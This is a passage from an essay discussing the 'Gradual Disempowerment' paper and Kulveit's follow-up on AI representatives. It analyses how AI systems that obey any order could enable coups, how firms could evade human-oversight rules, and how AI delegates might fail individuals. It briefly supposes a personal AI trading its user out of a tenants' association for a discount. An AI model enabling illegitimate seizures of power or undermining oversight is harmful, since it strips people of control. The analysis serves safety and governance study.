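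The argument about dependence on the state is the strongest of the three, since it applies even if everyone involved means well. It doesn't follow that redistribution is a mistake, because people without wages would be worse off without it. A government would have less power to threaten them if a constitution guaranteed their payments, or if the payments came from shares they owned, than if ministers set the amount each year.

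Owning shares might not stop people from losing power. The paper cites Beren Millidge's observation that English landowners entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence over what the economy does, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. Shares might protect people from absolute disempowerment but not from relative disempowerment.

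Competition disciplines a firm only for the benefit of those who can pay. It will keep the retailer's prices low as long as its customers have wages. If AI companies become the main buyers of land, energy and machinery, competition will push suppliers to serve them instead. Competition is also what makes firms give up human oversight, so it isn't only a safeguard.

The example of pensioners holds up better than one might expect. Politicians court them because they vote, regardless of what they contribute. But they vote in a country where other people still work, pay taxes and serve in the police, and nobody knows how secure their votes would be if nobody did those things.

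### When nobody can refuse an order

A president who loses an election and wants to stay in office needs soldiers to surround the parliament, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep paying both. If the plan needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 0.8 probability of cooperating, the probability that all ten cooperate is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If AI systems that obey any order replace eight of them, the probability rises to 0.8², or 0.64.

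Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. One public refusal might make the whole plan fail, or one early success might lead everyone to comply. The direction of the effect is still clear. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government has to avoid antagonising its security forces, who can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and that individual members can refuse orders. AI could remove both restraints, and could also help a government predict protests and stop them before they grow.

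If an AI's objective counts the state as a single unit, a coup by the president needn't lower the score, because the army, the treasury and the courts still belong to the state. The score may even rise, since the president can now do things that parliament used to prevent. If the objective counted individuals, the score would reflect the options lost by everyone who could no longer protest or campaign. A score based on each person's share in collective decisions would reflect the loss sooner, because every voter's share would fall to zero on the day the president ignored the election result.

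A designer could instead have the AI refuse illegal orders, as a good officer should. This is attractive when the order is plainly illegal, but in a disputed election each side will say that the law supports it, and the AI's refusal could decide the outcome although nobody elected the AI or its developer. A more modest safeguard is to require several people to approve any use of force by the AI. If ten commanders had to agree, each with the same 0.8 chance of agreeing, the probability of success would go back to about 0.11, and the decision would stay with people who answer to a court.

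That safeguard against coups could also delay an emergency response, such as the defence of a city, because ten people take longer to agree than two.

### A representative for each person

If firms and governments will have powerful AI anyway, one remedy is to give everyone else an AI of their own. Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other measures, AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests and can keep pace with automated institutions. A tenant's delegate, for example, could read every clause of a lease, check it against the law and negotiate with the landlord's system at any hour.

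About four months after the paper, its first author argued in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) that this would not be enough. He first asks whether firms and states would have representatives too. If not, someone has to explain how ordinary people came to have AI while the richest organisations went without. If so, the organisations could afford better ones.

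Kulveit argues that AI could widen the advantage large companies already have over individuals. A large company can now hire better lawyers than the person suing it, but both sides think with human brains. The company's case can be no cleverer than its best lawyer, and a person with a good lawyer can match that. Once both sides use AI, the company can buy much more computing power, and a cheap model may lose to an expensive one. He adds that firms may gain more from AI than people do. A firm has to spread its thinking over many employees, who misunderstand each other and lose information along the way, and AI could remove that handicap.

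Kulveit presents this as a bet. He wants a theory of how bargaining turns out when one side reasons better than the other, and says his research group had to cut its experiments on the question to almost nothing for lack of money.

A simpler reason to expect unequal representation is that a large party can spread the price of an AI over many disputes. This holds even if everyone can buy the same system at the same price. Suppose a landlord has a dispute worth 100 with each of 1,000 tenants, and a better negotiating system costs 1,000. The landlord would pay 1 per dispute, but a single tenant would have to pay 1,000 to win at most 100, so only the landlord would buy it.

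Tenants who pooled their money could have the same system for 1 each. Kulveit doubts this would happen smoothly. A firm can design its AIs to share information and follow one strategy, while personal AIs serve people with different aims and have trouble acting together. A personal AI that considered only its own user's interests might accept a private discount in return for the user leaving the tenants' association. The remedy for individuals therefore depends on their ability to form groups, and an AI that ignored groups when planning would serve its own user badly here.

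Unequal skill also matters less in some disputes than in others. In the bargaining model used for Dina and Omar, each side gets what it would have without an agreement plus half of the gain from agreeing. Negotiating skill isn't part of that formula, but a more skilled negotiator could still help its client by finding a better alternative to agreement, misleading the other side or wearing it down. If the law fixes the size of a deposit and the notice a landlord must give, the landlord's AI has less to win by negotiating. A cheap representative that reliably points out a tenant's legal rights might then be nearly as useful as an expensive one.

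Kulveit concludes that representatives would help at the margin, and that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the earlier paper argues that states will come under the same pressure as firms to stop depending on people. A state strong enough to protect a tenant from a company with a thousand times her computing power could also ignore her. Citizens would therefore need ways to control the state that don't rely on it needing their labour or taxes.

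His post also objects that the wishes these representatives would act on come partly from the surrounding culture, much of which AI may come to produce. A representative that pursued whatever its user wanted would not protect the user from a firm that had changed those wants. An AI that increased people's control without asking for their goals would avoid part of this problem, because it would keep other options open in case they changed their minds. But its estimate of what people would manage to do would still depend on what they know and believe, which the same firm could influence.

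### Limits on what an institution may ask for

Firms and governments will go on using AI, often for useful things, so developers need to decide what it should refuse to do for them. For example, an airline might pay for a website assistant that its passengers use. The airline can reasonably tell the assistant to discuss only flights, because that leaves passengers no worse off than having no assistant. But if the airline tells it to hide passengers' right to a refund, the airline gains control by taking some from them. A developer could allow instructions that limit what an assistant does and forbid those that turn it against the person using it.

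The same test is harder to apply to a state, because a state's legitimate work includes taking options away from people. A tax office that uses AI to find unpaid tax rightly reduces the control of the people it catches. This differs from a government using AI to find its critics in its purpose, and in whether a court, a legislature or a free press can find out about it and stop it. A developer that tried to make these judgments for every government would itself become a powerful institution. It could avoid some of these judgments by refusing a short list of uses, such as disabling an election, no matter who asked.

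Kulveit and colleagues propose broader limits in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax revenue from AI to pay for human participation in important work. They don't present these as lasting solutions. Each gives up some of the value that AI could create, and the more it gives up, the more a firm gains by evading it. A rule that a person must approve every loan could easily result in one employee approving 2,000 a day, too many to review properly.

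To detect that kind of evasion, regulators would have to measure how much influence people still have. The paper suggests tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, how much money they spend unsupervised, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. None of these measures control in bits. A bank could let AI make nine decisions in ten and keep either the most important one or the least important one for its directors, and the first figure would be the same in both cases if every decision counted equally. The figures would be most useful as warnings to investigate further.

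The argument from defence also applies to national limits. If some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to keep their institutions dependent on people, the countries whose citizens have the least control could end up with the most powerful economies. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that such limits need international coordination. Even without it, a country could begin with limits that barely weaken its position against other states. For instance, requiring several officers to approve the use of AI against the country's own citizens needn't slow down its air defences.
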